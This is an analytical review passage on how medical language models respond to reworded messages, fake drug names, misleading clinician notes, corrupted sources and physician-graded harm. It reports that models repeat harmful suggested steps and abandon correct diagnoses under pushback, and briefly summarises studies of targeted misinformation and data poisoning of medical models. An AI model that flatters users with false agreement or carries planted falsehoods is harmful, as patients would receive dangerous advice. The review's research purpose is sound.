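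A change in a model's answer is easier to interpret if physicians have read the same rewrite. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, made this comparison with 6,232 scenarios, 7,356 annotations by ten physicians and 226,191 responses from five models. The scenarios are versions of 1,954 cases, which come from Reddit posts, messages attributed to cancer patients, and exam-style case descriptions. Physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario:

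- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department?
- Does the patient need a test, a referral or another medical resource?

Two of the rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. A "colourful" rewrite added words such as "really" and "very", and an "uncertain" one added phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". The tone rewrites covered only the Reddit posts and cancer messages, with 295 scenarios each. For each case, the correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version.

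On the original versions, GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, scored 91.7% and the physicians scored 90.5%. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is better at triage, because its score comes from the majority of three runs, while the physicians' score comes from individual answers. The physicians also had an advantage, because each one's vote helped decide the correct answer. Even three people tossing coins would each agree with their majority 75% of the time.

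GPT-4o lost 10.11 points when messages were rewritten in a colourful tone, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, lost 15.91. Physicians lost about five points on similar rewrites. Part of their loss is an artefact, because different physicians had set the correct answers. The rewrites may also have changed the meaning of some messages, in which case a model was right to change its answer.

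Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewrite. The next table gives the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four rewrites.

| | Accuracy on original versions | Home care | Visit | Tests or referral | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
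| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |

(The paper's own summary gives DeepSeek's change on visits as −12.5. Its detailed results average −22.5, which is also the figure needed to reach −14.2 overall, so the summary probably contains a misprint.)

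GPT-4o and Llama lost a few points, while Qwen and DeepSeek lost enough to make them hard to trust with patients' own wording. A developer therefore can't apply one model's failure rate to another.

The comparison with physicians is weaker than it looks. Their change of +0.8 is largely a result of how the cases were chosen, because Gourabathina and colleagues kept only cases in which the physicians' majority view had not changed. After the colourful rewrite, the majority view on home care changed in 59 of 223 cases. Some of those changes may be due to the tone and others to different physicians reading the two versions. A second group of physicians reading the unchanged message would have separated these two effects, as repeated runs do for a model.

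The colourful tone alone lowered GPT-4o's score by an average of 5.4 points on the stable cases, about half the original drop of 10.11. Gourabathina and colleagues regard the results on stable cases as a conservative lower bound. That seems fair, because cases on which physicians keep agreeing are probably easier.

MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed least, but it was also the least accurate to begin with. A program that always gave the most common answer would be completely unaffected by wording, and it would have scored between 83.8% and 85.5% on the three questions, well above MedGemma's 74.2%. Developers should therefore consider stability only alongside accuracy.

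On visits, MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men. When the experimenters swapped the genders, the model was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases that had originally described women, so much of the gap seems to come from differences between the cases rather than from the words "he" and "she".

### Unnecessary visits and missed visits

Developers cannot tell from a fall in accuracy who gets hurt, so Gourabathina and colleagues plotted two error rates. The harm rate mainly measures how often the model failed to recommend necessary care, although the paper's definition also mentions care "inappropriately recommended". The overburden rate measures how often the model escalated care unnecessarily, such as by sending someone to a clinic when the physicians thought home care was enough.

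Most models had higher overburden rates than the physicians, and rewording often raised them further. Qwen was an exception on home care, where it overburdened patients less than several other models did, but some rewrites greatly increased its harm rate. When deciding on visits and tests, DeepSeek had high rates of both overburden and harm under several conditions.

Two cases from the paper show that making a patient's message sound less certain can push models in opposite directions. In the first, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for tests. All five models agreed at first, but after the rewrite they all recommended a test or another resource. In the second, a cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty swallowing, and the physicians wanted a visit and further investigation. After the rewrite, four of the five models recommended neither.

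The stomach patient might lose an afternoon and some money, and could have a side effect from an unnecessary procedure, but the cancer patient might go without treatment for a serious complication. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that under-triage can directly harm patients, while over-triage more often leads to avoidable healthcare use.

Accuracy gives equal weight to unnecessary visits and missed visits. Suppose a rewrite causes 50 unnecessary visits and five missed visits per 1,000 messages, and a developer considers a missed visit 100 times worse. The five missed visits then account for ten times as much harm as the 50 unnecessary ones. Unnecessary visits still matter when millions of people use a product, because they fill clinics and may lead patients to ignore the advice.

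Earlier experiments by the same group found errors in a different direction. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine rewrites on four models, including GPT-4, and found that the loss of accuracy reduced the care that patients received. The results below show the size of the shift in recommendations, in per cent, for five of the rewrites, averaged over the models.

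| Rewrite | Shift in advice on home care | Shift in advice on visits |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Swapped gender | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 |

Even extra spaces had an effect, which surprised Gourabathina, according to MIT News. Typing errors shifted the advice less than a colourful tone did. The evidence that typing errors led to less care was weak, since the estimated rise in reduced care on the home-care question was 0.96 points, with a margin of 2.64, and could easily be zero. For visits, some of the published rates of reduced care are higher than the rates of changed advice, so the two must be calculated from different bases and a developer can't combine them.

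*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of cases. The students recommended home care more often, by about 37% on average, while the models almost never recommended it and nearly always wanted tests or other resources. This result and the finding of reduced care can both be true, because one compares models with people and the other compares a model's answers to original and reworded messages. For example, rewording might reduce the number of patients a model sends to a clinic from 95 to 92 out of 100, when physicians would send 80.

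In *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewording often increased unnecessary care, which disagrees with the 2025 result. The studies used different models, instructions and rewrites, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Developers should not assume that rewording makes a model safely overcautious, so they have to record the direction of each error in their own product.

When GPT-4 turned cases into conversations or summaries, the students recommended more home care and fewer resources, while the models' recommendations changed less. Format may therefore affect human readers more than it affects models. Clinicians who review summaries of a company's chatbot conversations may judge a case as milder than they would from the full text.

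### Patients who write in other languages

Translating a message changes far more of it than altering its tone does. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages. It grouped the languages by how much text is available for training models, from English and Spanish with the most to Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali with the least.

One test measured consistency within each language. The experimenters mentioned a risk factor, such as a family history of disease, and then ruled it out, which should not have changed the answer. They scored how similar the answers were with and without this addition, with higher scores meaning greater consistency. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.781 in the best-supported languages and 0.743 in the least-supported ones. MMedLlama, a medical model, fell from 0.657 to 0.573.

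These similarity scores are hard to turn into a failure rate. They could rate "You should go to hospital tonight" and "You need not go to hospital tonight" as close because the two sentences share most of their words. Yun and colleagues' framing experiment gives some evidence of this problem. Their repeated and reframed pairs had almost the same similarity, although the reframed pairs reached the same conclusion less often.

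In another test, which is easier to interpret, *CLINIC* told the models to abstain if they were unsure, then measured how often they did so instead of giving a wrong answer. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, abstained 90.67% of the time in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but only 24.50% in the four least-supported languages. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell much less, from 90.67% to 84.00%. A Somali speaker using Phi-4-mini would therefore have much less warning than a Russian speaker that an answer was a guess.

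Language differs from tone as a trigger because it affects the same people every time. A patient's tone may change from one message to the next, but someone who speaks only Hausa gets the model's weaker performance in every conversation. An average over all users would hide this if few of them speak Hausa.

Differences within a language may matter too. Yun and colleagues found no significant difference between technical and plain English in how strongly the framing affected the answers, which is reassuring about patients who don't know medical terms. But the plain questions still came from tidy templates, so the result is weak evidence about dialects or the grammar of people still learning English.

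### How closely the tests resemble real use

Language models wrote the tone rewrites in all three studies by Gourabathina's group, and some of the rewrites are odd. GPT-4o's instructions for the colourful tone included the example "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?", which few people would type. Chang and colleagues' physicians found the same problem in many robustness tests.

Other rewrites read naturally but may change the meaning. In the cancer patient's message, "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing", which could describe a milder symptom. The physicians still recommended a visit, so the models that stopped recommending one were wrong by the study's standard. But Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove the two messages are medically equivalent.

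Yes-or-no questions also miss some of the worst failures. The question about visits covers a clinic, urgent care and an emergency department, so a model that told someone with a heart attack to book a clinic appointment would get the same mark as one that told them to call an ambulance. Xiao and colleagues' five-step scale would catch this error. Yes-or-no questions also differ from real chatbot conversations, in which the model writes several paragraphs, often with conditions such as "go to hospital if the pain spreads", and can ask questions before it answers.

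*Sense and Sensitivity* told each model that it was a clinical decision support system, and the models wrote about the patient rather than to the patient. Only about a fifth of the scenarios use patients' messages, and the rest are exam-style cases. A developer of a patient-facing model would do better to send the messages to the finished product, with its usual instructions and settings, and grade the replies that patients would see.

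The models tested are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and the 2025 studies used even older models. These experiments show that accurate models can be sensitive to wording, but the results are a poor estimate of how often a current chatbot fails. The newer evidence covers only parts of the problem. Yun and colleagues reworded questions for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Xiao and colleagues tested triage in chatbots from July 2026, but neither study tested how rewording affects triage.

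Xiao and colleagues' results give no reason to prioritize testing reworded messages over testing plainly described emergencies. On its first attempt, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in four of 50 emergencies (8%), although the messages had no special rewording. The urgency it recommended showed a major change between the two attempts for two of 150 questions. Both rates rest on few cases, and they have different denominators.

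The three studies that compare tones and gender cues share authors, questions and many of the original cases, so their agreement that wording can change a recommendation is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be. The framing experiment provides some independent support, because a different group found an effect, though a smaller one, using different questions and newer models.

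### Turning changed answers into a failure rate

Rewording experiments supply the third term of expected harm, the failure rate given the trigger, though it has to be derived from the published results. On the 202 stable cases, rewriting the message in an uncertain tone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on visits from 96.0% to 86.6%, adding about 19 errors.

A developer first has to separate those errors into missed visits and unnecessary visits. If five of the 19 were missed visits, the pair "uncertain message, missed visit" would have an added failure rate of 5 / 202, or about 2.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The developer would also need to count the failures that occur without the rewrite, because a patient who writes hesitantly is exposed to both kinds of failure.

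The experiment can't provide the severity weight, since a missed visit might concern a harmless rash or a clot in the lung. It also can't provide the trigger share, because experimenters make every message in a test group uncertain, while real patients decide how to write, and many of the original Reddit posts were probably hesitant already. To find the share, researchers have to define what counts as an uncertain message and count such messages in real conversations. As with typing errors, the count should separate patients with warning symptoms from the rest.

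## Experiments that alter or falsify medical facts

Researchers test knowledge robustness by changing the medical content of a message, rather than its wording, or by changing the facts that the model relies on. They make four kinds of change, which people often treat as the same even though each calls for a different answer.

| Change | Example | A sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| One correct name replaces another | "Advil" instead of "ibuprofen" | The same advice |
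| The message names something that does not exist | "Can I drink alcohol with dimicillin?" | An admission that the model cannot identify the drug |
| The message makes a false claim | "Antibiotics cure flu, so how long should I take them?" | A correction before any other advice |
| The model's own source is wrong | A leaflet in the product's database gives ten times the maximum dose | The true dose, or a warning that the sources disagree |

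### Brand names and generic names

Replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name is close to rewording, because the medicine is the same, and patients often do it. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in medical exam questions. Two physicians removed any swap that made a question wrong or ambiguous, leaving 378 questions from an American set and 348 from an Indian one.

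Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the better open models of the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time in a direct multiple-choice test, but they did not reliably use this information in longer questions.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions, which nearly always use generic names. They found overlaps with an open training corpus for 99% of the American test questions and 34% of the Indian ones. However, accuracy fell less on the American set, which simple memorisation doesn't easily explain. A model might still recognise a long, memorised question with one name changed, but the experiment can't show whether this happened.

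*RxScribe Bench* (2026) provides newer evidence from models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions. The models had to identify each medicine's generic name, which the prescriptions never give. GPT-5.6 produced 600 fabricated medication details in about 600 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro 530 and Muse Spark 1.2 446, while Claude Opus 5 did worse than all three. The models more often gave the wrong active ingredient for a real product than invented a drug entirely. A wrong ingredient could easily hide an allergy or an interaction. The task is harder than Gallifant's because the model also has to read an image, so the results don't show that models have become worse with brand names.

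Gemini fabricated fewer medication details than GPT-5.6 but more details overall, so their ranking depends on whether the developer counts all errors or only the dangerous ones.

Chatbots also introduce brand names themselves. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health advice, answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline used its brand name, Zoloft, 35.3% of the time when people asked about themselves and 16.5% when a clinician asked. A patient who reads "Zoloft" in one answer may well type it in the next message, so developers should expect brand names to appear routinely in patients' conversations.

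### Substituting one medical entity for another

*Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks* (Xian, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a different test. It replaced a wrong option in a multiple-choice question with the name of another drug or disease, leaving the correct answer unchanged. In the paper's example, the question asks what is likely to be elevated in a patient, and the correct answer is blood pressure. The model answered correctly until "parathyroid hormone" replaced "creatine phosphokinase" among the wrong options.

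The replacements came from lists of about 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases. The experimenters placed all the names on a numerical map, called an embedding, in which related names lie close together. They then chose each candidate name e<sub>j</sub> with probability

p<sub>j</sub> = h(k, e<sub>j</sub>)ⁿ / Σ<sub>i</sub> h(k, e<sub>i</sub>)ⁿ

where k is the correct answer and h is the distance between two names. Setting n to zero makes every name equally likely. A negative n favours names close to the correct answer, which are easy to confuse with it, and a positive n favours distant and often obscure names.

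For GPT-3.5, a random drug name turned a right answer into a wrong one 9.1% of the time, and the setting of n that caused the most errors raised this to 11.2%. For an eight-billion-parameter medical model, tuning n raised the rate on disease questions from 9.5% to 18.5%. The tuned rates come from deliberately searching for errors, so the random rates are a better guide to accidental ones. Even the random rates have limited use here, because patients rarely give a model four options. The nearest equivalent is a question such as "Is this shingles or eczema?", in which the patient's wrong guess could lead the model away from the right answer.

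### Drugs that do not exist

A patient may name a non-existent drug after misreading a packet or misremembering what the doctor said. To test how a model responds, experimenters invent a name, check that no real drug has it, and ask the model about it as if it were real. Allaf and Ozcan also based their orthodontic audit on fabricated entities.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, studied why some invented drug names are more likely than others to mislead models. Many drug names end in one or two standard syllables that indicate the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. The researchers made two fake names for each of 653 real drugs, one with the real ending and one without it. Ampicillin, for instance, became "dimicillin" and "dimiglimto". They asked ten models what each drug was, with "non-existent drug" among the options, and also asked ordinary questions,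 such as whether the drug was effective for a condition.

The models accepted fake drug names as real more often when the names had real drug endings. Some accepted "tablecillin", for example. Two small medical models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, did worst on the open questions and often accepted even nonsense words without such endings. In the multiple-choice test, larger models were more likely than small ones to be misled by the ending. So neither medical training nor larger size is a safe substitute for testing.

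Mo and colleagues read 70 answers in which a model accepted a fake drug as real and found that 79% contained claims they could trace to real drugs. A patient might then be told the dose or side effects of a real antibiotic under a false name. Most of the answers expressed no doubt.

Real drugs can suffer from the same shortcut. The experimenters estimated how much of a model's response to a real name comes from the ending alone:

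affix score = (p<sub>ending</sub> − p<sub>nonsense</sub>) / (p<sub>real</sub> − p<sub>nonsense</sub>)

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the drug's definition, or to treating it as real. Suppose p is 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so three quarters of the signal comes from "-cillin". (The published scores average this ratio over ten sets of fakes.)

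The small open model OLMo had an affix score of 2.27 for the antihistamine antazoline, meaning it was more confident about invented names with the same ending than about antazoline itself. It also described antazoline as having the mechanism of naphazoline, a different drug. Drugs that appeared less often in OLMo's training data tended to have higher affix scores in the multiple-choice test, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). Developers testing for mix-ups between real drugs should therefore start with uncommon ones.

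The models' explanations would not help a patient notice the mistake. Meditron chose the class definition for 42 of 70 fake names with real endings, and only two of those 42 explanations mentioned the ending.

Prompting the models to reason step by step made them more cautious about fake drugs but slightly reduced their recognition of real ones. This drop could matter most for new medicines, because a model can't easily distinguish a drug approved after its training from a fake one. A patient may stop taking a new drug if a chatbot questions whether it exists. Looking the name up in a current register of medicines would probably be safer than prompting the model to be more cautious, since the register would list the new drug but not the fake one.

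### False claims in the conversation

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what happens when the user gives the model wrong suggestions. The user is a clinician rather than a patient, but the study is valuable here because the wrong suggestions are labeled by severity.

Researchers took 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave each one to language models in three forms: alone, with notes from an expert clinician, and with misleading notes. The misleading notes left out the true diagnosis and included three to six wrong next steps, which might delay a necessary treatment or add an unnecessary invasive procedure. A medical student drafted these steps, and an experienced clinician checked that an inexperienced doctor could plausibly suggest them. The researchers instructed the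 models to analyse the case independently and not to copy the clinician.

Clinicians then read the full cases and rated the 259 wrong steps on the World Health Organization's scale of harm. "Moderate" harm needs more than minimal treatment, "severe" harm needs a life-saving or other major intervention or has major lasting effects, and "death" means the error probably caused or hastened death. The clinicians rated 13 steps harmless, which left 246. A second clinician rated 114 of the steps and agreed with the first on 78.1% of them. Where they disagreed, the experimenters kept the more severe rating, so the labels lean towards severity.

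The experimenters ran every case 20 times on 21 versions of eight models. The next table gives the percentage of harmful steps that a model repeated in at least one run.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.5 | 90.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 11.1 |
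| Average of all 21 versions | 58.4 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 32.1 |

Most models repeated the more dangerous steps less often. In 14 of the 21 versions, the rate fell with every increase in severity. GPT-4o, however, repeated severe steps about as often as mild ones. The percentages for "death" fit a total of 27 steps, so GPT-5's 25.9% is seven steps and Gemini's 11.1% is three.

It is less clear that the models were resisting the misleading notes. They might have proposed some of the harmful steps without them, especially the mild ones, which can be as ordinary as an extra test. Compared with reading the case alone, the notes raised the overlap between the model's recommendations and the harmful steps by about half a percentage point at most for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 34.2 points for GPT-4o. Much of Gemini's row may therefore reflect steps it would have proposed anyway, and the rates may fall from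 left to right partly because models rarely propose fatal steps.

The misleading notes also made the models list the true diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Expert notes raised the rate by 20.4 points, although some of this increase came from copying, because the experts' lists contained the true diagnosis.

In another test, a simulated clinician disputed the model's diagnosis, arguing for the correct one if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

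| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis | Gave up a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, instruct version | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anyone. GPT-5 with high reasoning kept its correct answers, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments. A developer who tested models only with false claims would pick the model that changes its answers least, and might not notice that it also rejects correct information from patients, such as a specialist's confirmed diagnosis of a rare disease.

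### From clinicians' errors to patients' beliefs

Patients also arrive with a diagnosis and a plan in mind. A model that copies a wrong plan from a doctor's notes could presumably copy one from a patient's message, and the patient is less able than a doctor to spot the mistake. Lopez and colleagues stress that the copied advice looks like the model's independent view. A patient who writes "I think it's just reflux, I'll take an antacid and see" and gets the same plan back may take it for a second opinion.

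These rates don't carry over to conversations with patients, because the experiments use difficult hospital cases and the clinicians' arguments are short, polished and technical. Models may also defer more to someone who sounds like a doctor. GPT-4o showed a similar shift with notes that real clinicians had written for another study, but nobody in these experiments played a patient.

The simulated clinicians sometimes gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis and sometimes just asserted it, as a patient might. GPT-5 in its non-reasoning mode gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 42.9% with reasons to 73.9% without. Developers therefore can't assume that a patient's bare assertion will be more or less persuasive than a doctor's argument, and have to test this on their own product.

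### Prompts and repeated answers as remedies

Lopez and colleagues tried three simple changes to the prompt on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, added a line in which the clinician admitted being unsure, or did both. On average, the models then repeated 20.7% of the mild steps at least once, down from 53.1%, and 19.0% of the moderate ones, down from 53.5%. The models kept the benefit of expert notes.

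The prompt changes reduced the most dangerous errors much less. The repetition rate for steps that could cause death fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these steps before the change and between 37.0% and 51.9% afterwards. There were 27 such steps, so its count went from 11 to between 10 and 14. That difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the prompts reduce these errors. A patient-facing product could use a similar instruction, such as a reminder that the user may be mistaken, and its developer would need to check the effect separately for the most dangerous claims.

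A second remedy is to generate 20 answers and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of them. This cut the average rate at which models repeated steps that could cause death from 32.1% to 5.3%, and mild steps from 58.4% to 21.8%. It also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps from expert notes, and the company has to pay for 20 answers instead of one. GPT-4o and Llama still repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal steps because they made the same mistake in most runs.

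### Corrupted sources

Sometimes the patient's message is fine but the model's information is wrong. The error may be in the training data or in a document that the product looks up before answering (retrieval). *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2024) compared models' accuracy with no document, with a correct document and with one that supported a wrong answer. This is a good template for testing a product because it measures the benefit of retrieval and the damage from a bad document on the same questions.

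Somebody can also corrupt a source on purpose. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues showed that a tampered model can spread chosen falsehoods while performing as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A developer who tests the model with the usual exam questions could therefore miss the tampering. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) raises a similar concern about models trained indiscriminately on text from the web.

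The likelihood of tampering is hard to estimate because it depends on whether someone has a motive and access. A year without an incident is weak evidence about the next year. By contrast, patients misremember drug names at a fairly steady rate, which a developer can estimate by sampling conversations. An attacker can also choose the topic on which an error would do the most damage. Controlling who can change the model and its documents, and giving the threat its own entry in the hazard log, makes more sense than inventing a precise probability.

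An error in the product's entry for a drug, deliberate or not, puts everyone who asks about that drug at risk on the same day, whereas a patient who gets a drug name wrong puts only one conversation at risk. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users asked about that drug, 30,000 people a week could receive the same false answer. Generating 20 answers and taking the majority would not help, because all 20 would rest on the same wrong entry.

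Retrieval from a vetted source, such as the official drug label, is still an attractive way to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) compares what models know about a drug's uses with what they know about its contraindications, the conditions in which a patient should not take it. It also tests a step that looks up answers in the drug's label, and separates the results by whether the label contains the answer. This matters because a lookup can't supply a fact that the label lacks. Some safety facts appear only on the label, so a model that relies on the general literature could miss them.

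The drawback of relying on labels is dependence on a single source. An outdated label would mislead every patient who asked, and a product that answered only from labels would have to turn away questions they don't cover. The data-poisoning paper suggests instead checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as "drug A treats disease B". This gives some protection if the graph is independent of the model's other sources, but the check will miss any error that both contain.

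### Rarer triggers and worse consequences

Experiments that alter medical facts, like those that reword questions, can't measure how often their triggers occur in real use. They therefore don't establish that altered facts are rarer than rewording but more dangerous, though that ranking seems natural because every patient has a writing style and few ask about a drug that does not exist. It is reasonable to guess that invented drugs and tampered sources are rare, but brand names surely are not, and mistaken beliefs about causes and treatments may also be common.

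The evidence on severity is better but narrow. Lopez and colleagues planted 246 harmful steps, and their percentages imply that 88 of these (36%) were labeled "severe" or "death". But the experimenters wrote the steps to be harmful, so patients' own mistakes may be much milder. The drug-name experiments include no labels for patient harm, and an invented name could lead to a wasted trip to the pharmacy or to a dangerous dose.

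The failure rates also count a step as repeated if the model repeats it at least once in 20 runs. This is much more likely than the model repeating it in a typical conversation. A model that repeats a step in 5% of conversations has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

On average, the models repeated steps labeled potentially fatal about half as often as those labeled mildly harmful. Suppose a death counts as much as 1,000 mild injuries, and patients suggest both kinds of step equally often and are equally likely to act on the reply. The potentially fatal suggestion would still carry roughly 500 times the expected harm. The two would rank equally only if patients made the mild suggestion about 500 times as often.

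A single average for "false claims" would hide that difference. Averages can also hide individual failures. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 across 690 scenarios but scored zero on at least one. Contradictions about medication were among the topics where scores varied most. The study comes from John Snow Labs, a company that makes medical models, and GPT-5 did the first round of grading although it was also one of the models tested. A developer would do better to rank "patient proposes to stop insulin, model agrees" separately from "patient blames a cold on wet hair, model agrees", and to test the first far more heavily even if the second occurs every day.

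## Studies in which physicians grade the harm

Researchers can count how often a model goes wrong when they reword messages or falsify facts. To judge how serious the errors are, researchers ask physicians to read a model's answers and assess what would happen to a patient who followed them.

### Harm scales and their weights

Researchers have borrowed scales that hospitals already used to grade harm. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a scale for incident reports with five levels: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. Its levels depend mainly on how much an injury limits the patient's functioning or quality of life. The World Health Organization's levels, which Lopez and colleagues used to label misleading treatment advice, depend more on the treatment the injury requires. If a patient needs emergency surgery but recovers fully, the harm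 might therefore be rated severe on the WHO scale but only moderate on AHRQ's.

Staff normally use these scales after an incident, when they know what happened to the patient, but a physician grading a chatbot's answer has to imagine both the patient and the injury. "Drink plenty of water" is harmless advice for most people with a fever but could be dangerous for someone with severe heart failure.

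Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google took this approach early. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), they had clinicians rate how severe and how likely the harm from each answer would be, using definitions based on AHRQ's. The clinicians judged that about 6% of the answers from Med-PaLM, Google's medical model, could lead to harm, about the same as for other clinicians' answers.

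A severity scale only puts harms in order, so adding them up requires a weight for each level. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues count a moderate harm as eight mild ones and a severe harm as 24. They tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes barely altered the ranking of the models, rather than asking people how bad the harms are.

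This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a developer comparing failures needs weights that reflect how bad the harms are. The top step on the NOHARM scale presumably covers death as well as serious injury, and few people would accept that 25 cases of upset stomach are worse than one death.

### Severe errors in consultations between doctors

NOHARM contains 100 cases based on real electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The patient does not take part in the exchange. The doctor has already seen the patient, picked out the relevant facts and put them in medical language, and will read the reply before acting on it.

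Physicians picked 149 candidates from a database of 4,356 consultations, altered details so that nobody could identify the patients, and kept ten cases in each of ten specialties. Eight language models then proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

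| Rating | Should the doctor do this? | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Yes | Leaving it out, with potential for severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) harm |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 3, 2 or 1 | No | Recommending it, with potential for mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) harm |

In NOHARM, an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise it drops one step. Lopez and colleagues kept the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed, so the same error could be "severe" in their study and "moderate" in NOHARM.

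The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. A doctor who did nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases.

Someone who does nothing can make only errors of omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must include an action that all three physicians considered critical. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the models. If that share holds for the weakest model, it omitted a critical action in about 20% of all cases, or roughly half of the cases that included one.

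Because of the weights, these omissions sharply lower a model's weighted coverage. Suppose a good answer to a case contains one critical action (weight 24), one moderately important action (8) and two minor ones (1 each), for a total of 34. A model that recommends everything except the critical action covers three of the four actions, but its weighted coverage is 10 / 34, or 29%. If it had left out a minor action instead, its weighted coverage would be 97%.

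Some of the omissions may be less serious than they look. The grading software often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it, and many omissions concern counselling and follow-up. A specialist who writes "start warfarin" may expect the doctor to arrange the blood tests, but a patient who reads it may not know that the tests are necessary. This kind of omission could therefore do more harm in a patient-facing product than in the setting that NOHARM imitates. But many of the listed actions are orders that a patient can't place, so a developer of a patient-facing model would need a new list.

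### Variants of the same consultation

Each NOHARM case also has ten variants. Specialists reviewed 20 machine-written changes to the case, such as an extra item of medical history, and chose ten that should not affect the advice. All the models did worse on these variants, though the drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general models.

Wu and colleagues show the size of the decline only in a chart, which plots worst-case performance against the number of variants. The worst score tends to fall as the number of variants grows, even if the changes to the case have no effect, so readers can't tell from the chart alone how much of the decline comes from the added details.

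Scores for versions of the same case were closely similar, with an intraclass correlation between 0.5 and 0.85. Differences between cases therefore accounted for 50% to 85% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions of the same case accounted for the rest. The medical problem thus affected the scores at least as much as the irrelevant details around it. A developer with a fixed number of physician hours would probably learn more about severe errors from new cases than from more versions of old ones.

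The researchers also typed the original cases into several clinical products by hand. Wherever both results were available, the products scored lower this way than through the programming interface. The slightly different timing of the two rounds may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to test the finished product.

### The randomised study of physicians

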